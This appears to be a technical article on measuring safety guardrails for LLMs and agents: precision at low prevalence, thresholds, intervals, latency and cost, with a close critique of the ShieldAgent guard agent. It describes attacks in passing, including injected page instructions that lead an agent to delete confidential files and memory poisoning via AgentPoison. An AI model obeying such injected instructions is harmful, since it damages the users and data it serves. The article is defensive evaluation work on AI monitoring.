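# Precision, recall and cost of large-model safety guardrails: model calls, latency and fair reporting

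## What a guardrail decides, and how its errors and costs are measured

A guardrail is a component that inspects the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and allows, blocks or flags them. Developers put guardrails around large language models (LLMs) because safety training doesn't prevent all unsafe behavior, and because a company that deploys a model usually has its own rules that the model's maker could not have trained it to follow. Every guardrail lets some unsafe items through and stops some harmless ones. If the guardrail runs on a large model, each check also costs money and takes time. A guardrail's reported performance depends heavily on how its developers count these errors and costs, and several common ways of counting make guardrails look better than they are.

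### What a guardrail reads, and how it decides

The simplest arrangement puts one check on the user's prompt and another on the model's reply. Models that reason in writing before they answer also produce a reasoning trace to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guardrails, gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its reply, but its reasoning trace has already described ways to do it. Of the 18 guardrail models tested, 14 performed best on prompts, next best on replies and worst on reasoning traces.

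A guardrail's job is harder when the LLM is an agent, meaning that it acts by calling tools (mail, files, payments, a browser). The guardrail has to judge a proposed tool call, and often it cannot do so from the call alone. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document. The paper's guardrail therefore reads the whole trajectory so far (the task instruction and every observation and action) together with the proposed action, and returns pass, hold or block.

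Guardrails range from a list of patterns to a second agent. Fixed rules match text against patterns, or tool calls against a list, and need no model. They are fast, but crude rules can be nearly useless. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, compared a pattern-based guard with an LLM judge. The pattern guard flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the harmless ones. The LLM judge flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones.

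A guard model is a language model that makes the guardrail's decision, usually in one call. Some developers fine-tune a model for this, training it further on examples labelled safe and unsafe, as Meta did for its Llama Guard series. Others put the policy and a question in the prompt of a general-purpose model. A company can then change its rules by editing text, but the cost depends on which model it picks. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of this set-up, GPT-5.5 followed the supplied policies best, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 performed comparably at a much lower cost.

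A guard agent plans and makes several model or tool calls to reach one decision. Lin and colleagues found that a guard agent called GuardAgent took 5.3 to 7.0 seconds per check on average, depending on the benchmark, while a fine-tuned guard model took roughly one second on the same material.

The probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, is at the low end of the range in computation. It adds very little if the guarded model has already computed those activations. Some guardrails don't fit neatly into one kind. DreamGuard, for example, is a small recurrent network trained to predict where a trajectory is heading, but like a probe, it reads activations, which come from a separate, frozen language model.

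### Four outcomes and one formula

"Positive" here means unsafe. When a guardrail checks an unsafe item, it either flags it (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN). When it checks a safe item, it either flags it (a false positive, FP) or lets it pass (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe items that the guardrail catches
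- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that it wrongly flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are really unsafe
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all checks
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Recall concerns only the unsafe items and the FPR only the safe ones, so neither moves when unsafe items become rarer, provided the items themselves stay alike. Precision mixes the two groups. Write π for the prevalence (the share of all checked items that are unsafe), R for recall and F for the FPR. Out of all checks, a share πR is unsafe and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is safe and flagged. Hence

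precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take a guardrail with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and let it make 100,000 checks.

| Prevalence | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 26.3% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 95.0% |

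The guardrail is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 55 of its flags are wrong for each one that is right, yet its accuracy has gone up. Accuracy is nearly useless in this range because a guardrail that never flagged anything would still be 99.9% accurate in the last row.

This is why a balanced benchmark misleads. On a test set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe items, a guardrail that wrongly flags 5% of safe items and catches 90% of unsafe ones raises 5 false alarms for 90 catches. In deployment, safe items outnumber unsafe ones by a hundred or a thousand to one, so the same guardrail would raise 500 or 5,000 false alarms for every 90 catches. Yet most test sets contain a large share of attacks. The prompts in *TRACE* are 57% unsafe. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven published evaluations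 and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the eleven varied the share.

F1 also depends on prevalence, because it is calculated from precision, and a guardrail can get a fairly high F1 without telling harmful prompts from safe ones. A guardrail that flagged every prompt in *TRACE* would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 57%, which gives an F1 of about 73%. Five of the 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below 67% on prompts. An F1 in the seventies can therefore mean very little, and readers need the test set's prevalence to interpret it.

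Rewritten in odds, the formula sets the ratio of right flags to wrong flags equal to π/(1 − π) times R/F. So for half of all flags to be right, R/F must reach (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that at a prevalence of 1%, the tool must flag true cases at 99 times the rate at which it flags innocent ones. For the guardrail in the table, R/F is only 18. To reach 99 without losing recall, it would have to cut its FPR from 5% to about 0.9%.

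*StepShield* does this calculation for its own monitors. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of its test set, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of 8.1%. The pattern guard's precision was hardly better, at 8.9%, while the LLM judge's was about 60%. If rogue runs made up 1% of traffic, even the judge's precision would fall to about 15%.

Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the prevalence to assume, so it seems most honest to report precision at several values. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%. Its developers take that figure from earlier work on malicious user queries and describe it only as the closest proxy they have. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks of agents to be a small and unknown share of sessions, and compute precision at prevalences from 1% to 10%.

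The kind of safe items in a test set matters, as well as their number. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression detector on tool names and simple behavioural features. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks at 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A test set padded with easy safe items will therefore give a lower FPR than the detector would have in a busy deployment.

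All these ratios also assume that the benchmark's labels are correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, re-examines the items that benchmarks labelled harmful and the model passed as safe. It judges 77% of them to be labelling errors, including paraphrase exercises, mild jokes and obvious hyperbole. That may well be right, since cautious annotators do label harmless items as harmful. But the developers were judging their own model's misses, and an audit that rereads only a guard's apparent errors can raise the guard's score but not lower it.

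### The operating point and the curve behind it

Most guards compute a score and flag the item when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the FPR. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A deployed guardrail runs at one point on this curve, its operating point. The best operating point depends on the prevalence of unsafe items and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

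A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable operating point. The logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.879, and they set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On test data it caught 77.1%, with an FPR of 19.2%. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When unsafe items are rare, only the far left end of the ROC curve matters, where the FPR is tiny, but most of the area lies under the rest of the curve.

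Some guard models have a fixed decision rule, so they give one operating point instead of a curve, and that point changes with the data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which is trained to detect harmful content, on two datasets. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85% at an FPR of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, it caught 54% at an FPR of 10%. An operator who monitored only the FPR would have seen almost no change. In a more extreme case, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which develops a probe for agent trajectories, reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-4B had a precision of 1.00 and a recall below 0.01 on one benchmark. It raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. Precision without recall, or recall without the FPR, is not good evidence that a guard works.

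When the developer can choose the threshold, one sensible method is to base it on an acceptable rate of false alerts. Lin and colleagues run DreamGuard on n safe trajectories, record the highest risk score in each, and sort these scores from low to high. For an acceptable rate α, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 safe trajectories and a rate of 5%, that is the 95th score. Using the highest score in each trajectory matters because an agent may take dozens of steps, and a false alert at any step interrupts the task. Allowing a 5% false-alert rate at each step would interrupt far more than 5% of safe tasks.

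The budget holds only for traffic like the calibration set. DreamGuard's FPR was 3.7% on unseen trajectories from the benchmark that supplied its calibration data, but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks with the same thresholds.

### How far to trust a rate from few examples

Recall is measured only on the unsafe items in a test, and FPR only on the safe ones, so a test of a thousand items can still have too few of one kind to give a reliable estimate. The textbook confidence interval is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate, n is the number of relevant items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when n is small or p is near 0 or 1. For example, if a guardrail flags none of 50 safe items, the interval has zero width, as though the FPR were known to be exactly 0.

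Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated benchmarks whose true rates they had set themselves. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

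The Wilson interval's extra terms pull its centre towards one half and stop it from shrinking to zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from its own simulations, and its software uses Wilson by default for yes-or-no results. With a few hundred items, the choice of formula hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 positives in which the textbook interval for recall runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%. Both intervals are about seven points wide, which matters more than the half-point difference between them.

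Small tests can easily rank guardrails by chance. In their live trial, Lin and colleagues ran each guardrail alongside a working agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. DreamGuard reached a "safety rate" of 72.92% (35 of 48 cases) and the runner-up reached 66.67% (32 of 48), with Wilson intervals of 59% to 83% and 53% to 78%. Because both guardrails faced the same cases, a case-by-case comparison is fairer than checking whether the intervals overlap, but with a net difference of three cases, an exact paired test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. The agent had a safety rate of 18.75% with no guardrail at all, so the safety rate does not measure guardrail recall alone.

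Small test sets leave more uncertainty about precision when attacks are rare. Another of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, based on word frequencies, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true FPR could still be around 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could then be anywhere from 77% to 100%, and at 0.1% the range would be far wider.

### What a check costs

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early toolkit from Nvidia that sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation along flows that a developer has written. For each message, the software makes three model calls. The first turns the message into a short standard description of what the user wants. The second decides what should happen next if no written flow applies. The third writes the reply. Each call needs the result of the one before, so they must run one after another.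 Together they took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an unguarded reply.

The toolkit checks safety with extra calls to a general model, which answers one yes-or-no question about the user's message and then another about the reply. With both checks on, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, it blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. Half the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% were, error rates like these would mean that two of every three blocked prompts were harmless.

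The number of model calls is a crude measure of cost and a poor guide to latency. Suppose one guard makes a single call and writes 240 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), while another sends the same item to four short prompts at once, each of which returns a single word. The second guard reads roughly four times as much text but normally finishes first. If its four calls ran one after another, its delay would roughly quadruple and its bill would not change. *NeMo Guardrails* contains both patterns. Its check for invented facts samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, and those samples do not depend on one another, unlike the three steps of its dialogue chain.

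Token counts better reflect the resources a guardrail uses, but input and output tokens affect delay differently. A model reads its input largely in parallel and writes its output one token after another, so long outputs cause most of the delay. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that returned only a label took 68 milliseconds, while one that reasoned first wrote about 238 tokens and took about 10 seconds. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and generates 44 to 93 tokens a second, compared with 24 to 31 for rivals with 20 to 26 billion parameters, but with reasoning switched on it can take longer to respond because it writes more. The rivals are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so the smaller guard's clear savings are in memory and serving cost. Its developers don't claim that it uses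 less computation per token.

API providers charge more per output token than per input token. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a three-stage guardrail that averages 3.6 calls and 3,979 input tokens per case, about three times the input of a single direct question. Its dollar cost depended mostly on the number of output tokens.

Even the number of output tokens does not determine cost, because prices differ so much between models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied models that grade answers, a task measured in the same way as guarding. One OpenAI model, Terra, produced 0.66 times as many output tokens as Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, but cost 7.99 times as much. Discounts for repeated prompts also affect cost, and OpenAI's cache already held about 80% of the prompt tokens that Terra read.

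Users feel wall-clock time, which an average describes badly, so operators report percentiles. Half of all checks finish within the P50 latency (the median), 95% within P95 and 99% within P99. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a specialised judge was 277 times cheaper per judgment than GPT-6 Astra, about 13 times faster at the median (0.15 seconds against 1.89) and about 16 times faster at P95 (0.24 against 3.86). The slowest model in the comparison had a P95 of 23.2 seconds, which included retries after the provider rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit. Such long delays matter more for agents than for chat. If an agent's task needs 20 checks in a row and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the P95 is 64%.

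Local and API models are hard to compare on these scales. API providers bill per token and hide the hardware, and the measured delay includes the network, the provider's load and any processing the provider doesn't disclose. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), the slowest judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which its maker sells as lightweight, at 5.9 seconds per prompt; the larger GPT-5.1 took about 4. A local model costs the same whether its processor is busy or idle, so the price of a check depends on throughput, the number of checks or tokens the hardware processes per second. Operators raise throughput by processing many requests in one batch, but each request may then wait a little longer. The guard with the lowest delay on an idle machine may therefore not be the cheapest under full load.

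When a guard shares hardware with the model it protects, the most informative measure may be how much computation it adds relative to running that model alone. *PGuard* (2026) measured this on one fully loaded processor. Adding a second large model as a guard raised computation to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model, while a guard built into the protected model raised it to 1.036 times. *PGuard* also reports the time to the first token of the reply and the time for each later token, because a guard can slow one without slowing the other.

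### Checks that hold up the action and checks that run alongside

A check that must finish before an action can proceed adds its whole delay to the user's wait. *NeMo Guardrails* checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and shows the user nothing until the reply has passed the output check. DreamGuard also runs its check before each tool call, and the average delay of 25 milliseconds is short enough to make this practical.

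A guardrail can also run in parallel with the model it checks. It can read the prompt while the model generates a reply, or read the reply as it streams, and stop the reply if it finds a problem. If the guardrail finishes before the model does, the user waits no longer than they would without it. A guardrail can also give its verdict before the rest of its output. *Protect* (2025), a guardrail for businesses, does this so that the system can act immediately, then writes an explanation for the log. *Protect* reports the time to the verdict, when the system can act, separately from the time to the full explanation.

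Running the guard alongside the model is less safe, because by the time the verdict arrives, a reader may already have seen the first half of a harmful reply, and a payment or file deletion may be impossible to reverse. Abbasi and colleagues study the latest check in this range, an audit that scores each session after it has finished and sends the suspicious ones to an analyst. Speed hardly matters there and an expensive guard may be affordable, but recall then measures the share of hijacked sessions identified after the damage is done.

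## ShieldAgent: checking only the rules that an action touches

A company's written policy can contain hundreds of rules, and only a few of them apply to any one action. The cheapest way to enforce such a policy with a language model is to put all of it in one prompt, but the model then overlooks many violations. Asking about each rule separately finds more of them, at the price of dozens of model calls. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, present a guard agent that takes a middle course. It identifies the action that the protected agent is about to take and checks only the rules attached to that action. (An unrelated guard model, fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B, has the same name.)

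Leaving out irrelevant rules should lower the FPR as well as the cost. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation in 0.6% of its single-rule checks, and its errors are independent. It would flag 16.5% of harmless items if it checked 30 rules per item, but only 5.8% if it checked ten. Checking fewer rules could also lower recall, because a guardrail cannot enforce a rule that it fails to retrieve.

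### From a policy document to weighted rules

Most of the preparation happens once, before ShieldAgent runs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracts each policy from the policy documents, along with its definitions, scope and source reference. It then translates each policy into rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". This gives a rule such as "no deletion until the user confirms" an exact meaning that a program can test against a sequence of events.

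Rules combine predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given step. An action predicate names something the agent does, and a state predicate describes the circumstances. One of the sources is the public handbook of GitLab, a platform for software projects. It forbids users to access, modify, delete or pass on confidential information without authorization. From this policy GPT-4o extracted, among others, a rule about deletion:

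(`is_confidential_data` AND NOT `user_authorized`) IMPLIES NOT `delete_data`

Some rules only record how facts are related and don't constrain any action. For example, data that contains private information is in the class GitLab calls "red data". Chen and colleagues include these rules because doing so can compensate when the guardrail gets a predicate wrong.

The first extraction is rough, so two clean-up passes alternate. In one, GPT-4o rewrites rules that are inaccurate, combine several conditions, or can't be tested from what the agent sees and does. If the budget is limited, the software starts with the vaguest rules. It treats a predicate as vague when its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is close to those of many other predicates, and it rates a rule by its vaguest predicate. In the other pass, the software groups similar predicates and GPT-4o merges the duplicates.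 The process stops when neither pass changes anything or the budget runs out, and human experts may then correct the result.

Next, the software sorts the rules by action. It links two state predicates if they occur in the same rule or have similar embeddings, then divides the linked predicates into clusters and merges any clusters that a single rule connects. Each action receives every cluster that contains a rule mentioning it, and the weighted rules in those clusters form the action's rule circuit. The circuit for `delete_data` therefore also includes rules about confidentiality that never mention deletion. This protects recall, but it could make some circuits large, and rule retrieval saves less work as circuits grow. A predicate as common as user authorization probably occurs in many rules, and the merging step would put them all in one cluster.

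Finally, training gives each rule a weight, using actions with human or simulated labels of safe or unsafe. Weights are needed because language models make mistakes when they turn policies into logic. Even the prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote for this step contains a mistake. Its example translation of "only authorized users can access personal data" is a formula in which authorization and a legitimate need together imply access, which reverses the implication. Taken literally, the formula means that every authorized user with a legitimate need must access the data, and that nobody is forbidden to. GPT-4o did not always copy this error, since the implication in the GitLab deletion rule runs in the correct direction.

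*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often extracted rules are defective. Its system also turns written policies into rules for agents, and it tests each candidate rule against the agent's list of tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates from an airline's customer-service policy and 13% of those from a shop's. In one case, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. When a stronger model did the extraction, six of its 91 candidates still relied on an argument that their tool does not accept. ShieldAgent's clean-up passes might catch defects like these, but Chen and colleagues track how vague the rules are from one round to the next, not how many are wrong.

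### One deletion, checked step by step

Suppose a web agent working in GitLab is about to delete a file of customer records because a page it read contained an attacker's instructions. ShieldAgent extracts the action predicate, `delete_data`, from the agent's output and retrieves the matching circuit. It then searches its memory for workflows that checked similar rules and uses them as examples when it plans this check.

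The plan has to find a truth value for each state predicate in the circuit. The deletion rule has two predicates, whether the file is confidential and whether the user authorized the deletion. ShieldAgent can use three operations to find these values. "Search" looks through the agent's earlier observations and actions for relevant information. "Binary-Check" answers a yes-or-no question. "Detect" sends content to moderation services, which cover images, video and audio. In this example, Search might find the user's original request and a description of the file, and Binary-Check would then return "yes" for confidential and "no" for authorized. If a value is still missing after the plan has run, ShieldAgent writes another plan. Once it has all the values, a fourth operation, "Formal Verify", runs a program that tests the rule and, in this example, finds that the deletion would break it.

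A broken rule does not yet decide the verdict. ShieldAgent combines the rules in a Markov logic network, a model in which a state of affairs becomes more probable the more weight it has in satisfied rules. Specifically, the probability is proportional to e raised to the summed weights of the satisfied rules. ShieldAgent computes this once with the action taken and once without it, leaving all other predicates as they are, and allows the action only if

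P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

Write S₁ for the total weight of the rules satisfied if the agent acts, and S₀ for the total if it does not. If the two probabilities add up to one, their difference equals tanh((S₁ − S₀)/2), which always lies between −1 and 1. In the example, deleting the file breaks one rule and leaving it alone breaks none, so S₁ − S₀ is minus the weight of that rule. With a weight of 2, the difference is −0.76. With a weight of 0.2, it is −0.10. If ε were −0.2, ShieldAgent would block the deletion in the first case and allow it in the second. (These weights are only for illustration.)

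If the user had authorized the deletion, the rule would hold whether or not the agent acted, and the difference would be 0. Chen and colleagues recommend a higher ε where safety matters more, but if a circuit contains only prohibitions, the difference can never exceed 0, so any positive ε would block every action, including permitted ones. The useful values of ε in such a circuit lie between −1 and 0, and changing ε within that range trades recall against the FPR. The published tests give only one accuracy and one FPR for each guardrail in each setting, so they don't show this trade-off.

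Training uses the same difference and penalizes the weights only when it has the wrong sign. If a faulty rule counts against a safe action, the penalty pushes that rule's weight down. If no rule counts against an unsafe action, the difference and the penalty are both 0, so training cannot supply the missing rule.

ShieldAgent returns the verdict, a list of the violated rules and a written explanation. The explanation makes it more practical than a guard model that returns only a label, because an operator can look up the clause in the handbook. The formal verification proves only that the verdict on a rule follows from the truth values, which a language model may have supplied. If the attacker's page also contained a false claim that the file's owner had approved the deletion, Binary-Check might well mark the user as authorized, and the verdict would then be wrong even though the logic was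 valid.

Yu and colleagues point out that ShieldAgent uses a model at run time, while their own rules run as ordinary code and decide in microseconds. The code relies only on tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 46.5% to zero. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but there were only 16 such tasks, so the drop could be due to chance. Code can easily check whether the user named the recipient of a payment, but deciding whether a file is confidential often requires a model's judgment. ShieldAgent's extra model calls could be worthwhile for rules that need such judgment.

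### Which parts save calls, and which only move them

Rule retrieval saves work because ShieldAgent doesn't check rules outside the circuit. The pseudocode shows that ShieldAgent also saves work within the circuit by reusing truth values it has already found. If five rules depend on whether the user is authorized, it needs to determine this only once. Merging duplicate predicates during preparation makes this reuse more effective.

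The workflow memory stores procedures that worked in earlier checks. ShieldAgent still makes a planning call each time, but the memory can make the first plan more likely to succeed, so that ShieldAgent does not need a second. It is unclear how much planning this could save, because the paper's prose describes one plan for the whole circuit, while its pseudocode retrieves workflows and plans separately for each rule.

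A second, short-term memory stores the protected agent's interaction history as a key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results that a language model computes while reading a text. The model then does not have to reprocess the whole history at every step, which saves computation and time but does not reduce the number of model calls. The cache presumably helps only the models that ShieldAgent runs itself, since outside customers cannot directly access GPT-4o's intermediate results.

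The last saving comes from two small local models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of InternVL2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters that reads text and images, using one for Search and the other for Binary-Check. Each question sent to them replaces an API query but is still a model call. The design is sensible because such a call should cost far less than one to GPT-4o. However, a fall in API queries then reflects both work avoided and work moved to the operator's own hardware.

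### A benchmark built from the same rules

Chen and colleagues built their own test set, ShieldAgent-Bench, because earlier benchmarks supplied tasks but not trajectories labelled with the policies they violate. It covers six web environments: an online shop, a content-management system, Reddit, GitLab, maps and the customer-relations program SuiteCRM. A web agent called AWM carried out the tasks, complying with every policy in the safe trajectories. To produce the unsafe ones, the researchers attacked the agent with AgentPoison, which plants malicious examples in its memory or knowledge base, and AdvWeb, which secretly alters elements of the web page. The paper calls these agent-based and environment-based attacks, respectively. Human annotators then reviewed every trajectory's label and the policies it violated.

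The unsafe trajectories fall into seven categories, including unauthorized access, hallucination and delayed harms such as repeated failed logins that lock an account. The benchmark has 1,080 rules. Of the three earlier benchmarks in the comparison, only ST-WebAgentBench has any rules, and it has 36.

The design favours ShieldAgent in one respect. The researchers aimed each attack at a policy they had already extracted, so every unsafe trajectory breaks at least one policy in the set. A real deployment would also include harmful actions that no policy covers, and a guardrail that enforces only written rules would let them through. The three rival guardrails received the same policy, which makes the comparison fairer, but the absolute figures are probably too high for all four.

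The size of the test set is also uncertain. The main text gives 960 instructions and 3,110 unsafe trajectories, but a table in the appendix lists 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe trajectories, which add up to 3,110. The main text also describes each sample as one instruction with one safe and two unsafe trajectories, which would make 2,880 trajectories for 960 instructions. The appendix table seems the most reliable, since its rows add up and its total matches the number in the text. If it is correct, half of the trajectories are unsafe.

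### What the comparison found

The comparison has three baselines. "Direct" prompts GPT-4o once, with the complete policy and the trajectory, to give a verdict and list the violated rules. "Rule Traverse" queries GPT-4o about each rule in turn and flags the trajectory once it finds a violation. GuardAgent has a model write and run checking code for each request.

| Attack | Guardrail | Accuracy | FPR | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
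|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based | Direct | 73.3% | 7.6% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.3 |
| | Rule Traverse | 82.0% | 18.1% | 69.0% | 27.1 | 75.3 |
| | GuardAgent | 81.4% | 14.3% | 55.9% | 13.6 | 62.3 |
| | ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 87.5% | 9.5 | 31.1 |
| Environment-based | Direct | 75.8% | 6.6% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.7 |
| | Rule Traverse | 81.6% | 15.0% | 75.0% | 31.5 | 80.1 |
| | GuardAgent | 84.8% | 10.7% | 70.0% | 14.8 | 58.7 |
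| | ShieldAgent | 91.7% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 11.2 | 33.8 |

Queries and seconds are averages per sample. ShieldAgent has the highest accuracy and the lowest FPR under both kinds of attack. It also leads in 13 of the 14 combinations of attack and risk category. The exception is hallucination under environment-based attacks, where GuardAgent reaches 88.1% and ShieldAgent 86.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are harder for ShieldAgent because detecting them often takes knowledge from outside the policy.

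Rule Traverse finds far more of the violated rules than Direct does, but its FPR is more than twice as high, as expected when many small errors add up. Its query count shows that it cannot have gone through all 1,080 rules. It has to check the full list to pass a trajectory as safe, and it passed at least 83% of the safe trajectories, or about 42% of the whole set. With an average of 29.3 queries and one rule per query, those lists cannot have averaged more than about 70 rules. This baseline must therefore also have used a narrowed list, limited at least to the rules of the relevant website. A guardrail that checked every rule each time would compare much worse with ShieldAgent than Rule Traverse does.

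### The headline figures, recomputed

The abstract reports that ShieldAgent does 11.3% better than earlier methods, with a recall of 90.1%, 64.7% fewer API queries and 58.2% less time. Averaging the two attack settings reproduces all four figures. The paper does not report how many unsafe trajectories each guardrail caught, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | FPR | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries | Seconds | Recall (estimate) |
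|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 | 56% |
| Rule Traverse | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 | 80% |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 | 79% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 | 87% |

ShieldAgent's savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are relative to Rule Traverse, the baseline that makes the most queries and takes the longest. Compared with GuardAgent, which is more accurate than Rule Traverse, ShieldAgent makes 27% fewer queries and takes 46% less time. Compared with a single direct prompt, it makes about ten times as many queries and takes five times as long.

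The 11.3% gain in accuracy is also measured against Rule Traverse, and it is a relative gain (91.05 / 81.8 = 1.113), equal to 9.3 percentage points. The results section describes Rule Traverse as the best baseline and reports a gain of 10.2%, which matches only the agent-based setting (90.4 against 82.0). But GuardAgent has a higher average accuracy than Rule Traverse. ShieldAgent still improves considerably on GuardAgent, by 8 percentage points, or 9.6% in relative terms.

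The 90.1% is the figure most likely to mislead. It measures the recall of violated rules, which is the share of each rule's violations that the guardrail lists, averaged over the rules. Chen and colleagues correctly label it as rule recall on their project page, but their abstract calls it "a high recall of 90.1%", which most readers would take to mean that ShieldAgent catches 90.1% of unsafe trajectories. The two measures can differ a great deal, because a guardrail that notices only one of three violated rules has caught the unsafe trajectory but has poor rule recall.

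Recall in the usual sense can be calculated from the accuracy, the FPR and the share of unsafe trajectories. If half are unsafe, recall = 2 × accuracy − (1 − FPR), which gives 87% for ShieldAgent. If two thirds were unsafe, as the description of the samples implies, it would be 89%. Both figures are a little below ShieldAgent's rule recall of 90.1%, which is possible because it can list a violated rule and still allow the action if the rule's weight is small. Direct's estimated recall is 56%, higher than its rule recall of 31.5%, but it still misses almost half of the unsafe trajectories.

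Chen and colleagues claim in their lay summary that ShieldAgent caught more unsafe behaviour than earlier guardrails, and did so more efficiently. This therefore holds on their own benchmark if "earlier guardrails" means Rule Traverse and GuardAgent. ShieldAgent's low FPR may be the more valuable result. Its ratio of recall to FPR is about 18, compared with about 8 for Direct, 6 for GuardAgent and 5 for Rule Traverse. So when unsafe actions are rare, a larger share of flags would be correct with Direct, which uses one prompt and little compute, than with GuardAgent or Rule Traverse, which use more compute.

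All these results come from GPT-4o. Newer models may be much better at following a long policy in a single prompt, which would help the Direct baseline most. An operator choosing a guardrail in late 2026 would need to rerun the comparison before paying for ten queries instead of one.

### What the counts leave out

The query count covers only GPT-4o and leaves out calls to the two local models and requests to moderation services. The time measurement is more informative because it should include whatever the local models add. But the time saved also depends on how the baseline ran. Rule Traverse took 77.7 seconds for 29.3 queries, or 2.7 seconds per query, so it apparently sent them one after another. Because its questions don't depend on each other, an operator could send them all at once and have the answers in a few seconds, though this would include some queries that an early violation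 would have made unnecessary. ShieldAgent has less to gain from this because some of its steps need the results of earlier ones. A parallel version of Rule Traverse might therefore be faster than ShieldAgent, though it would still cost more and raise three times as many false alarms.

The times in seconds also cannot be compared with those from other papers. GuardAgent takes about 60 seconds per sample here, roughly ten times as long as one of its checks took in Lin and colleagues' tests. Each sample in this benchmark is a trajectory of several steps, which may explain most of the difference.

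The count also excludes the preparation, in which GPT-4o extracts, rewrites and merges the rules. An operator does this once per policy and repeats part of it whenever the policy changes. If preparation took 5,000 queries, for example, ShieldAgent would have saved as many queries as that after about 1,300 samples, since it uses just under four fewer per sample than GuardAgent. For a busy service this is negligible. Rule Traverse also needs a list of rules, so it would require some of the same preparation.

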